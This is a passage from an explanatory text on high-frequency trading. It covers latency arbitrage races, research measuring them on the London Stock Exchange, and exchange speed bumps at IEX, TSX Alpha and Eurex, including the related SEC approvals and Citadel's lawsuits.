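Brogaard and Garriott argue that the firms behaved like competitors in quantity rather than price. In quantity competition, each entrant takes some of the business and the margin shrinks gradually, while two equal rivals competing on price are enough to eliminate the profit. The 2014 working paper *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, which they wrote with Pomeranets, reports that entrants took volume from incumbents and that earlier entries had larger effects. Incumbents narrowed their spreads after a firm that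 mainly posted orders arrived. The revenue data suggested that entry made high-frequency trading less profitable, whereas total revenue in Sweden held up despite new entry. Alpha was a new exchange with few fast traders at first, so each arrival could affect it more.

Breckenfelder reached a less favorable conclusion about Sweden in *Competition among high-frequency traders, and market quality* (2024). The study uses a reform that reduced the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. In the ECB's *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?* (2020), Breckenfelder explains how the reform sorted shares into groups. In one group, ticks fell relative to the share price but stayed within the range traders had already seen. In another, they fell to unprecedented levels, which made entry by high-frequency firms most likely. Comparing the groups helps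 separate the effect of competition from that of high-frequency trading in general, but imperfectly, because an unusually small tick can itself change trading.

Breckenfelder found that high-frequency traders did more speculative trading when they competed with one another. Liquidity worsened and short-term volatility rose, although Breckenfelder accepts that the larger trading volumes that come with competition tend to improve liquidity. On this account, competition can make a market more speculative without any firm losing share, because existing firms change how they trade.

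## London Stock Exchange, 2015: who wins and loses the speed races

The London Stock Exchange logs the failed attempts that the Swedish trade records leave out. Researchers have used these logs to observe the races directly and look for a pattern that Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) predicted in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*.

### Why racing pays when everyone has the same news

Budish and colleagues showed that a market maker can suffer adverse selection even when everybody learns the same news at the same instant and has equally fast computers, because an exchange processes messages one at a time. When public news makes a quote out of date, the market maker sends a message to cancel it while other firms send messages to trade against it. The market maker loses if one of their messages is processed first. Older theories mostly explained adverse selection by private information,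 with the market maker losing to somebody who knows more.

Suppose one firm offers to buy a share at a distance h below its current value and to sell at h above it, so the spread is 2h. Investors arrive I times an hour, and each pays the firm h. Public news arrives P times an hour. L is the average amount that a sniper gains, and the market maker loses, when a sniper wins the race that follows. (News that moves the value by less than h starts no race and counts as zero.) There are N equally fast firms. One quotes and the other N − 1 snipe, so each has a 1/N chance of getting its message in first. Their hourly profits are:

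sniper: PL/N

fast market maker: Ih − PL(N − 1)/N

If quoting paid better than sniping, a sniper would offer a slightly narrower spread and take over the quoting. If it paid worse, the market maker would leave the quoting to somebody else. The spread therefore settles where the two profits are equal:

Ih − PL(N − 1)/N = PL/N

Ih = PL

The amount investors pay does not depend on the number of firms, N. Investors pay enough to cover a market maker's loss in every race, but a fast market maker avoids that loss in one race in N. It keeps the difference, PL/N, which equals what it would have earned by sniping instead.

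A slow firm in the market maker's place never cancels in time, so it loses PL an hour. But at this spread it also takes in PL an hour from investors, so it breaks even.

Suppose investors arrive 100 times an hour, news arrives 20 times an hour, and each piece of news moves the value by 6 cents. With h at 1 cent, a successful snipe earns 5 cents, and Ih and PL are both $1 an hour. If there are five fast firms, each sniper makes 20 cents an hour. A fast market maker collects $1 an hour but loses four races in five, which costs it 80 cents, so it also makes 20 cents. A slow market maker collects the same $1 but loses all of it to snipers.

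In the 2015 version of the model, slow firms do not quote, because a fast firm could slightly undercut a slow firm's quote and still snipe it. In the example, this would earn the fast firm almost 40 cents an hour. A 2019 revision by Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim lets the other firms respond. The slow firm then cancels its quote and the extra profit disappears, so slow and fast market makers can coexist at the same spread.

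These profits are measured before subtracting the cost of speed. If any firm can enter the race by buying fast equipment, firms will keep joining until a 1/N share of the prize only just covers its cost. Fast firms then earn no more than slow ones after costs, but investors still pay the wider spread.

Every firm in the model maximizes profit, and the slow ones miss the prize only because they are slow. A fast firm with a rule against sniping would lose nothing as long as it was the one quoting, since quoting earns as much as sniping. However, the model has room for only one quote at a time, so several such firms would have to share the quoting.

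### Chicago and New York

Budish and colleagues tested these ideas on one well-known trade. The E-mini trades in Chicago, and shares in a large fund that tracks the same index trade in New York. When one price moves, quotes for the other are briefly out of date, and a firm can buy the cheaper of the two and sell the more expensive one.

The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-mini contract. The frequency of these opportunities depended mostly on market volatility. Budish and colleagues estimated that this single trade was worth about $75 million a year.

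Competition therefore changed which firms could win the arbitrage profits without making those profits smaller. A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react could have caught the typical opportunity in 2005 but would have missed it by 2011. High-frequency firms' margins in Sweden did fall, but those margins covered all their trading, not just arbitrage.

Firms spent heavily to keep up. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a privately built $300 million fibre-optic cable from 2010. It ran almost straight between the Chicago and New York markets and cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon beat it, because signals travel faster through air than through glass.

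### Finding the losers

In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) aimed to measure races regardless of what news triggered them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain the London exchange's messages for the 350 largest British shares. The data cover 43 trading days between August 17 and October 16, 2015, and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

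An ordinary record of the order book shows each order that somebody posted, cancelled or traded against, but leaves out requests that changed nothing. The messages that the exchange sends to traders also identify the losers of a race. A sniper usually sends an "immediate-or-cancel" order, which the exchange either fills at once or cancels. If the quote has already gone, the sniper gets a message that its order has expired. A market maker that tries to withdraw a quote too late gets an error message.

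Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book, at practically the same time. At least one had to be trying to take the quote, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. To exclude traders who were responding to the result of the first message, the researchers only counted messages that arrived within a set window after it. The window was the time the exchange took to process the first message plus 29 microseconds, the shortest time in which any firm could react to the result. It was typically about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

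In the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest British companies, the average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, two relevant ones would land within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day, so very few races can be coincidences. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost, because messages enter through several gateways and some take slightly longer than others.

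The races together took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for each stock but accounted for 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, or half a tick per share. Aquilina and colleagues calculated this value by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint ten seconds later.

### Who wins

Six firms won 82% of the FTSE 100 races and also accounted for most of the losses. The top firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%, while the runner-up won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. In the Swedish data, the fastest firm earned far more than the fifth-fastest, but the London results look more like the model's lottery among firms of nearly equal speed, with most other firms unable to compete. Around this time, the head of an American trading firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" of the race in the United States.

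Aquilina and colleagues divided the six firms into four that mostly sniped and two that did a lot of both sniping and quoting. The table gives each group's percentage of the total for FTSE 100 races.

| | Races won | Liquidity taken | Quotes cancelled in time | Liquidity provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four snipers | 54 | 57 | 21 | 11 |
| Two that did both | 28 | 22 | 61 | 31 |
| Everyone else | 18 | 21 | 18 | 58 |

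The most common trade in a race, with 34% of race volume, was one of the four snipers taking an order from someone outside the top six. Another 17% came from the four sniping the other two top-six firms, which both sniped and posted orders. If the races they won were of average value, the four together made about £57,000 a day from FTSE 100 races, before costs.

The two firms that also provided liquidity each won about 14% of races, and the four snipers averaged 13.5%. Providing liquidity evidently didn't stop a fast firm from winning races, but these win rates don't show that the two firms had bounded aims.

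Takers won about 90% of races, and liquidity providers won the rest by cancelling in time. This roughly fits the model, in which a slow provider never cancels in time and a fast one succeeds once in N races, where N is the number of firms competing. Fast firms provided 42% of the liquidity taken in races. If all six of them compete each time, providers should win about 7% of races (42% divided by six). With 3.3 competitors, the average number of participants in a race, the figure is 13%.

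Many market makers did not try to cancel their quotes. When the top six firms had a quote at stake in a race, they tried to cancel it about 35% of the time, compared with less than 8% for everyone else. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower trader realizes its quote is out of date, it has already learned that someone has taken the quote.

### How slower traders stay in the market

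The model predicts that slow firms can keep providing liquidity because the spread makes up for their losses to snipers. Aquilina and colleagues tested this using the realized spread after ten seconds, as in the Swedish study. The figures are in basis points and cover all 350 shares.

| Provider | In races | Outside races | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four snipers | −1.49 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Two that did both | −1.78 | 0.31 | −0.12 |
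| Everyone else | −1.93 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

All three groups lost money on resting orders that others took in races and made a small profit on the rest. Slower traders nearly broke even, as the model predicts, losing £30 per £1 million traded. The result depends on the ten-second horizon, since over one second or less the average realized spread in FTSE 100 shares is slightly positive.

The results for fast firms fit the model less well. It predicts that a fast market maker should earn as much as a sniper, but the two firms that did both market making and sniping lost a little on their resting orders. Speed also gave surprisingly little protection from sniping. The averages imply that races accounted for about 21% of the volume that the top six firms provided and 22% of the volume that everyone else provided. As a group, the top six did 0.22 basis points better than the others, mostly from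 trades outside races. The equivalent advantage for the five fastest Swedish firms was 0.48 basis points.

So slow firms were at a severe disadvantage in races but only a slight one in providing liquidity. This could explain why many slow Swedish firms stayed in business, and why market makers in the E-mini kept most of their share of volume even though snipers and other takers earned more.

The 58% of race liquidity from outside the top six came from investors and their brokers as well as slow market-making firms. The study does not separate the two groups, so the figure does not show that the slow market makers were doing well. A pension fund that has already decided to buy a share would pay about 3 basis points to take a resting order. If it posts its own order instead and loses 0.3 basis points to adverse selection, it is still better off, provided the order fills. It will therefore keep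 posting orders at a loss that would eventually put a market maker out of business.

The nine weeks of data also don't show how quickly any firm lost share, because they give a single snapshot and the odds formula requires shares at two dates. The six leading firms may have displaced dozens of others over the previous decade, or they may have been ahead from the start.

### What investors pay

Race profits came to about £132,000 a day across the 350 shares. Dividing this by the value of all trading gives what Aquilina and colleagues call the latency arbitrage tax, 0.42 basis points. Dividing only by the value of trading outside races, which bears the burden in the model, gives 0.53 basis points, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 share purchase.

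Without races, market makers would not need to recover these losses, so competition should narrow the spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the saving as

race profits ÷ spread paid outside races

The tax is 0.53 basis points and the spread paid on each trade is slightly more than 3 basis points, so this comes to 17%. In the numerical example above, the spread would disappear entirely, because the market maker's only risk is news that everyone sees. Real market makers also lose to traders with private information, and investors would still pay a spread to cover those losses.

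The 17% is a model's prediction, not an experimental result. It assumes that market makers pass on the whole saving and that the spread can shrink by any amount, but exchanges set a minimum price step, called a tick. If a share's spread is already one tick wide, ending the races would lead market makers to offer more shares at the same prices instead. In 2015, Budish and colleagues proposed a remedy called frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at one price.

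### Is latency arbitrage a myth?

Before this study appeared, the high-frequency trading industry tended to deny that latency arbitrage was much of a problem. In 2016 Bill Harts, who ran the lobbying group Modern Markets Initiative, said that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". According to Romero, defenders also argue that high-frequency trading makes markets more efficient and liquid.

Aquilina and colleagues concede that the change from human to electronic trading has on the whole made trading cheaper, and they think the tax is too small for ordinary households to worry about. But the races account for a fifth of trading volume, which makes them harder to call a myth. A firm's other trading may well improve liquidity while its sniping makes liquidity more expensive, so showing that high-frequency trading is good for investors overall would not settle whether exchanges should keep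 the races.

A more promising objection is that some of these races are not latency arbitrage. The researchers had data on messages but not on news, so they inferred that news had arrived when several firms acted at once. In about 12% of races, somebody had improved the best price within the previous 100 microseconds. In those races, the fast firms may have been competing for an attractive new order, perhaps from an investor's trading program, rather than for one that news had made out of date. The investor may have been happy to trade at that price, in which case the race did it no harm.

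Taking the quote was also risky. In 29% of races, whoever took it had lost money ten seconds later, though later news accounts for some of those losses. In 8% of races, the trade lost money and never looked profitable during the ten seconds. Snipers were evidently acting on signals that were usually but not always right. Sniping is therefore riskier than the model assumes, but still profitable on average.

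The estimates also depend on what counts as "the same time". Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis with fixed time limits:

| Longest gap allowed | Share of volume in races | Tax on all volume (basis points) | Saving without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method (about 200) | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

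A longer time limit detects races between firms with less advanced equipment, but it also counts traders who were reacting to the first trade. Whatever the limit, the method misses a firm that sees it is too late and sends nothing. If the best firms win so easily that the others stop trying, the method records no race, so it could show less racing in a market where selection has gone further.

Tax estimates for individual days were fairly steady, ranging from 0.31 to 0.54 basis points. Based on the tax rate, races were worth an estimated £60 million a year in Britain and $4.8 billion in stock markets worldwide in 2018. The worldwide estimate is $2.3 billion with the shortest time limit and $8.4 billion with the longest. These estimates assume that other countries' markets work like London's in 2015, but American shares, for example, trade on many more exchanges, so there are more chances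 for a price on one to lag behind another. The estimates also leave out futures, currencies and bonds.

Repeating the study elsewhere would be the best check, but the data are hard to get. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most regulators do not collect exchange messages, and exchanges are inconsistent about keeping them.

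## IEX: a delay for everyone and an order that moves out of the way

The American stock exchange IEX (Investors Exchange) tries to protect resting orders from snipers while keeping trading continuous. It handles messages one at a time, unlike the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed, but delays every trader's messages by 350 microseconds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved IEX as an exchange on June 17, 2016. WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* reported that exchanges that had opposed the approval were planning similar delays.

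### What an equal delay changes

A speed bump is a delay that an exchange deliberately adds to some or all incoming orders. IEX uses distance to create a delay of 350 microseconds. Traders connect to the exchange in Secaucus, New Jersey, and their messages travel through a box holding 61,625 meters (about 38 miles) of coiled optical fiber before reaching the matching computers in Weehawken. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so the coil accounts for roughly 300 microseconds of the delay, and the rest of the route adds the remainder.

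The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) gives these details and lists the exceptions to the delay. Price data from other exchanges bypasses the coil. So do IEX's changes to the prices of some resting orders, because IEX makes them inside its own system.

An equal delay cannot change who wins a race between two traders. If a sniper's order reaches the entrance 10 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation, it also leaves the coil 10 microseconds ahead. The SEC accepted in 2020 that the speed bump alone did not protect displayed orders or hidden orders at a fixed price.

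The delay does help pegged orders, whose prices IEX updates itself. Suppose a fund posts a hidden order to buy at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer on any US exchange. With the best bid at $10.00 and the best offer at $10.02, the fund is offering to pay $10.01. Prices elsewhere then fall to $9.98 and $10.00. A sniper that sells to the fund at $10.01 and buys the share back at $10.00 makes a cent, unless IEX lowers the fund's price first. Times in the table are in microseconds after the fall, and only the 350-microsecond delay is a real figure.

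| Event at IEX's order book | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sniper's order arrives | 150 | 500 |
| A market maker's cancellation arrives | 160 | 510 |
| IEX lowers the fund's pegged price to $9.99 | 250 | 250 |

Without the delay, the sniper reaches the fund's order 100 microseconds before IEX can reprice it. With the delay, the sniper arrives 250 microseconds too late. The market maker with an ordinary fixed-price quote loses by 10 microseconds in both cases.

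### The D-Limit order

Pegging protects an order only after prices elsewhere have changed, and the fastest firms often trade just before that. They see buyers withdraw from one exchange after another and sell to whoever is left. IEX tries to spot the same pattern with the crumbling quote indicator, a formula published in its public rulebook. The formula uses quotes from eight other exchanges to estimate the chance that a stock's best bid is about to fall or its best offer is about to rise. When the estimate passes a threshold, the indicator turns on for that side of the stock's market for up to two milliseconds.

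IEX first used the signal to make hidden pegged orders less aggressive. From January 2018 it also charged an extra fee to members that sent too many orders to take liquidity while the signal was on. The fee reduced such trading only slightly. IEX said this was because traders earned far more from sniping than they paid in fees, and because a federal rule capped the fee.

In December 2019, IEX asked the SEC to approve the discretionary limit order, or D-Limit, which extended the signal's protection to displayed orders. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2019) contains IEX's worked examples. In one, the best bid is $10.05, the best offer is $10.10, and a D-Limit order to buy is resting at $10.05. When the signal comes on, IEX immediately moves the order to $10.04. A sniper's order to sell at $10.05, sent at the same moment,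 is still in the coil and arrives too late to trade with the D-Limit order.

If the signal was wrong and the best bid stays at $10.05, the D-Limit order does not move back. It stays a cent behind the market, and it has lost its old place in the queue. Users therefore pay for the protection with missed trades. (Since March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *IEX Updates Rules for Discretionary Trading Orders* (2026), a D-Limit order that arrives while the signal is on keeps its original price unless the user chooses otherwise.)

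D-Limit needs both the signal and the coil. Without the coil, a sniper that noticed the change at the same time as IEX might trade with the order before it moved. With the coil, the sniper has to send its order about 350 microseconds before the signal comes on, which it can still do if it forecasts better than IEX's formula. Traders therefore compete partly on prediction instead of reaction time.

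Any member can use D-Limit, however slow its computers, because the exchange itself detects the news and adjusts the order. A delay that exempts liquidity providers gives a market maker time to cancel, but the market maker must still notice the news and act within that time.

### How much sniping the signal catches

IEX supported its proposal with data from September 2019, before D-Limit existed.

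| | Signal on | Signal off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading hours, average stock | 0.007% | 99.993% |
| Share of displayed volume traded | 24% | 76% |
| Resting limit orders that had lost money one second after trading | 76% | 34% |
| Average result for displayed orders after 10 milliseconds, per share | −0.36 cents | +0.45 cents |

The signal was on for an average of 1.64 seconds a day in each stock, or 0.007% of trading hours, but 33.7% of the orders priced to trade at once arrived in that time. This average exaggerates the contrast because it gives equal weight to thousands of stocks that hardly trade. The volume-weighted average was 5.9 seconds a day, or 0.025% of trading hours. Displayed volume while the signal was on was still almost a thousand times what would be normal for that much time.

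These figures suggest that the signal was on for roughly two-fifths of the displayed volume that soon lost money for the resting order. About 18% of all displayed volume (76% of 24%) lost money with the signal on, and another 26% (34% of 76%) lost money with it off. The signal probably covered a larger share of sniping, because many of the losses with it off would have come from ordinary price movements. But a firm that snipes on information the formula doesn't use, such as a move in index futures, may be able to trade before the signal comes on.

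The signal also gives false alarms. From January to April 2020, it correctly predicted the direction of the next price change in 75.5% of cases, weighted by volume. This test is lenient because it sets no limit on how long the change may take. The signal performed well during the market turmoil of March 2020, when it was on for 0.125% of trading hours and 22% of displayed volume traded while it was on.

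Most of the orders that arrived while the signal was on came from firms trading their own money. In those moments, these firms sent orders priced to trade at the midpoint or better for 6.8 times as many shares as brokers did. During the rest of the day, brokers sent such orders for 3.4 times as many shares as these firms did. In November 2019, three firms accounted for 55% of the trading against displayed orders while the signal was on, but only 13% of IEX's total volume. In London, sniping was similarly concentrated among a few firms.

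### Citadel Securities against the SEC

The SEC approved D-Limit on August 26, 2020. Citadel Securities, a high-frequency trading firm that by its own account handled about 40% of American retail share trading, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the decision. The court refused on July 29, 2022, in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022), an opinion by Judge Walker.

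Other exchanges had a stake in the case because, when IEX displays the best price in the country, they generally may not trade at a worse one. This rule protects only quotes that traders can execute "immediately and automatically". Opponents of D-Limit argued that other exchanges would have to respect a price that might disappear when somebody tried to trade on it.

Citadel argued that ordinary trading can turn the signal on. A broker might split a large order and send the pieces to IEX and several other exchanges at the same moment. The other exchanges receive their pieces first because IEX's has to go through the coil. Trades on those exchanges use up the best quotes, the signal comes on, and IEX's quote moves away before its piece arrives. Citadel said that 15% of the orders it sent to IEX for retail trades in May 2020 arrived while the signal was on.

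The SEC replied that a broker can send IEX's piece of an order slightly earlier so that all the pieces arrive together, and that many brokers already did. It also pointed out that Citadel usually buys shares for itself and then sells them to the retail customer, so it controls when its orders reach IEX.

Walker accepted both replies. He added that only incredible luck or incredible technology would let a trader hit these two-millisecond windows. That doesn't quite answer Citadel's argument, because an order that turns the signal on needs neither to coincide with it. The breakdown by type of firm is better evidence for the SEC. If ordinary large orders were often setting off the signal, brokers should have sent many more of the orders that arrived while it was on.

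In interpreting the word "immediately", Walker reasoned that even an intentional delay can be too small to matter. The delay in effect puts IEX 38 miles farther away, and traders already cope with similar distances between other exchanges. He put the delay at about an eleventh of a blink, but *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren’t Aware Of*, a letter by IEX co-founder Bollerman, put it at a thousandth, which is much closer to the true figure. The court also agreed that D-Limit was narrower than a proposal the SEC had rejected from Cboe, a rival exchange operator, to delay only takers by four milliseconds.

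The court considered only whether the SEC had acted reasonably and had substantial evidence, not whether D-Limit was good for investors, and it gave the agency "great deference" on technical questions. Most of that evidence came from IEX, but the formula was public, and the SEC noted that no opponent had used it to submit a rival analysis of latency arbitrage.

High-frequency firms disagreed about D-Limit. Hudson River Trading and IMC joined Citadel in criticizing it, while Virtu and XTX Markets told the SEC that it could improve displayed liquidity. Even a fast firm has good reason to want such an order if it loses more on its own quotes than it earns by sniping.

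### The same quarrel over options

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. One share can have hundreds of options, with different set prices and expiry dates, so when the share price moves, a market maker may have hundreds of out-of-date quotes at once. In September 2025, the SEC approved an options exchange run by IEX with the same 350-microsecond delay and a mechanism for cancelling or repricing market makers' quotes.

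Citadel sued again. Its lawyer told the court at an April 2026 hearing that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). This objection is stronger than it was against D-Limit, which is open to every member. The SEC had acknowledged that the options mechanism would directly benefit some market makers over other traders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, nevertheless ruled for the SEC on May 29. As in the first case, the judges found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage was harmful and that IEX's software identified it accurately.

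The options exchange opened on October 2, 2026, with only some of its planned listings. IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* gives tentative dates for adding the rest in five more stages, ending on October 30. IEX expects market makers to use the repricing tool for some options but not all. It is too early to know whether their spreads will narrow.

### One exchange or the whole market?

IEX grew slowly at first. In May 2025, nine years after it became an exchange, Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange* (2025) reported that it handled more than 2.5% of US stock trading. By the third quarter of 2026, its share was above 4%, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options. That was about 8.5% of trading on exchanges, since roughly half of all US share trading takes place elsewhere. If we take 2.5% and 4% as exact, the odds formula implies that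 IEX's volume grew about 3% a month faster than the rest of the market's. Traders were choosing IEX more often, but we can't tell from these totals whether D-Limit was the reason.

The independent evidence on trading costs is about IEX becoming an exchange, four years before D-Limit. IEX's *Boxes and Lines* summarizes research by Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, who found that market quality then improved in stocks where IEX had historically had a high share of trading. Approval as an exchange also gave IEX's displayed quotes legal protection, so the improvement may not have come from the speed bump.

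Large brokers were the main users of IEX's earlier protections. In September 2019, the two main hidden order types that used the signal made up 38% of IEX's volume. Brokers that also trade with their own capital accounted for 84% of that volume, brokers acting purely as agents for 7%, and proprietary trading firms for 9%. Snipers were still active on IEX then. To find out whether they left after IEX introduced D-Limit, researchers would need records that identify firms over several years, like the Swedish ones.

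D-Limit probably reduced sniping on IEX, but it can't have had much effect on the race across the whole market. Displayed limit orders made up only 13% of IEX's volume in September 2019, and 24% of displayed volume traded with the signal on, so D-Limit could have prevented trades making up about 3% of the volume on a small exchange. IEX now has 8.5% of exchange trading. Even if it had a proportional share of sniping and stopped all of it, a fast firm would keep more than 90% of its opportunities. The firm would still need the same microwave links and the same rank among its rivals to exploit them.

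IEX's method would also be hard to extend to every exchange, because its signal depends on quotes disappearing from other exchanges. If all exchanges used it, each would be waiting for quotes to change on the others first. Nasdaq and other critics warned the SEC that widespread copying could make displayed prices retreat everywhere at once when markets were under stress. The SEC said it would judge any such proposal on its own merits.

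## Delays for takers only: Toronto, Eurex and Cboe's refused proposal

An asymmetric speed bump can change who wins a race between two traders, unlike IEX's coil, which delays everybody equally. The exchange holds any incoming order that would trade against a resting order, usually for a few milliseconds, but processes cancellations immediately.

Suppose an exchange delays takers' orders by 3 milliseconds, and news has just made a quote out of date. A sniper's order reaches the exchange after 0.15 milliseconds, and the market maker's cancellation after 2. Without the delay, the sniper would trade at the old price, but the delay keeps its order from the book until 3.15 milliseconds, after the quote has been cancelled. Winners of London's races most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, so a 3-millisecond delay would protect even a market maker hundreds of times further behind.

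### The case for the delay, and the free option

In the model by Budish and colleagues, the spread settles where investors' payments to the market maker, Ih, equal the snipers' prize, PL. If a delay lets the market maker escape in a fraction q of races, snipers can win only the rest, and the condition becomes

Ih = (1 − q)PL

In the earlier example with five fast firms, a delay with q = 0.9 would cut the half-spread (h) that investors pay from 1 cent to about 0.12 cents. It would also cut each fast firm's profit from 20 cents an hour to about 2.4 cents.

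Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High‐Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, use a model that also includes traders who find out new information. Fast trading leaves these traders less time to profit before others react, so they produce less information. But market makers also lose less to them, so spreads narrow. High-frequency trading makes the market worse than this trade-off requires, and Baldauf and Mollner find that either batch auctions or a delay for takers would eliminate this additional harm.

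Critics reply that the delay gives the provider a free option. The provider can let the trade go through if the price stays where it is, and back out if the price moves the wrong way. Ordinary price movements over such a short time are so small that this option is almost worthless. A $10 share with a volatility of 20% a year typically moves about 0.005 cents in 3 milliseconds of trading. The option becomes valuable if the provider can find out about the waiting order.

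XTX Markets, which supported such a delay on an American futures exchange, told the regulator that the provider would not know about the waiting order. This is a good argument if the taker sends its whole order to one exchange, but brokers often split large orders among several.

Speed still matters under the delay. Le Moign (2024) points out in *Securing Passive Liquidity* that if the provider doesn't cancel, the first taker through the delay still gets the trade. Le Moign also cites an estimate by Khapko and Zoican that an asymmetric delay reduces investment in speed by 20%, while a symmetric one leaves it unchanged.

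### Toronto: quotes that vanish

TSX Alpha, the Canadian exchange where Brogaard and Garriott had studied the arrival of high-frequency firms, relaunched on September 21, 2015 with a random delay of one to three milliseconds. The delay applied to all orders except post-only orders, which can rest in the book but never trade against an existing order on arrival. Traders could enter and cancel post-only orders immediately, but had to pay a higher fee and meet a minimum order size, usually 500 or 700 shares.

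*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) studied 232 stocks from the main Canadian index. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 5,000 shares, and four exchanges including Alpha all show the best price. The fund's broker sends a piece of the order to each. Three pieces trade at once. A fast provider on Alpha sees those trades and cancels its quote before the fourth piece gets through Alpha's delay. Because the delay is random, the broker cannot reliably time the pieces to arrive together, as it can on IEX. According to Chen and colleagues, Baldauf and Mollner pointed out this drawback in 2015.

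Takers could get 85% of the shares that Alpha displayed before the relaunch and 34% afterward. The exempt orders caused most of the drop. When they were present, the proportion of displayed shares that vanished rose by about 70 percentage points, compared with about 6 when they were absent. Order sizes are further evidence of their role. In stocks with a 500-share minimum, orders for exactly 500 shares rose from 0.6% of Alpha's cancelled volume to 62%.

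Alpha's providers still traded with small orders. Trades that took place only on Alpha and left the best price unchanged rose from 18% to 46% of Alpha's volume, while trades that swept several exchanges and used up the orders at the best price fell from 46% to 23%.

On the day it introduced the delay, Alpha also began paying takers and charging providers, and it lost the legal protection that stops traders from ignoring an exchange's better price. To isolate the delay's effect, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, a rival exchange with almost the same fees. They also classed liquidity providers as fast or slow by whether their orders came through the direct connections that high-frequency firms use. The table shows what each group earned per share after 20 seconds, relative to slow providers on CX-2.

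| | CX-2 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Slow providers | 0 | −0.65 cents |
| Fast providers | +0.49 cents | +0.96 cents |

Fast providers therefore earned about half a cent a share more on Alpha than on CX-2. The paper's introduction gives a figure of more than a cent, but that appears to be how much wider the gap between fast and slow providers was on Alpha (1.12 cents). Slow providers did worse on Alpha than on CX-2 because they couldn't cancel in time and so traded against more of the orders that fast providers had avoided.

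So Alpha's delay did little for slow market makers. Only providers that could react in under a millisecond could benefit. These firms already had an advantage, and the delay gave them a new way to use their speed.

Among takers, however, a small lead now gave almost no advantage. If every delay between one and three milliseconds is equally likely, a sniper that arrives 10 microseconds before its rival gets to the book first only 50.5% of the time. It can improve its odds by sending several copies of the order, since each copy is another chance at a short delay. Chen and colleagues mention this as a known problem with random delays.

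### Did everyone else pay?

Providers on other exchanges had to trade with the large orders that Alpha's providers avoided. On the three other main exchanges, losses to adverse selection rose by 0.21 to 0.31 cents a share, according to Chen and colleagues, and providers widened their spreads to recover part of these losses. Across the four exchanges, the quoted spread rose by 0.24 cents from an average of about 3.5 cents, and the effective spread rose by 0.17 cents. The increase came almost entirely from expensive stocks with few shares on offer, in which one order often takes all the shares available at the best price.

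Alpha's providers had a reason not to pass on their savings by offering better prices. A provider alone at the best price gets the taker's order first, so it can't use trades on other exchanges as a warning. After the relaunch, Alpha matched the best price 36% of the time, down from 60%, and almost never set it.

Other researchers dispute the market-wide cost. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) reports no evidence that the relaunch affected market-wide trading costs, and *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence on speed bumps mixed.

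Chen and colleagues' finding about vanishing quotes is more reliable than their market-wide estimate, because it holds when they compare two exchanges in the same stocks over the same weeks. The market-wide estimate depends mostly on comparing the weeks before and after the relaunch, so anything else that widened Canadian spreads in late 2015 could distort it. They checked their results against matched American stocks and against three earlier occasions when a Canadian exchange had introduced similar fees without a delay. None of those occasions was followed by the same increase in thinly quoted stocks, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

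Alpha's share of trading fell from just under 15% to about 4% within a week, then recovered to 8–9% by December 2015. Markets Media later put it at about 5.4% and quoted Kevin Sampson of TMX Group, Alpha's owner, as saying that the company had never aspired to 10%. In 2023, Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay (TSX, 2023), which should let brokers time their orders again.

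### Eurex: protecting options quotes

The German derivatives exchange Eurex applies a fixed delay called Passive Liquidity Protection. An order that would trade on arrival waits one to three milliseconds, depending on the product, and any other order goes straight into the book. Eurex emphasizes that the rule distinguishes between orders, not traders, so a high-frequency firm gets the same protection as anyone else when it posts a quote and the same delay when it takes one.

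Eurex uses the delay for options, where a market maker may have many quotes to withdraw at once, and for some futures whose prices depend strongly on another market. Optiver's *The verdict is in for Eurex’s passive liquidity protection* explains that market makers can often send only one cancellation at a time, while takers can send orders against their quotes through several connections. Optiver is a market maker and benefits from such protection.

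The exchange started with currency futures and options, then extended the delay in stages:

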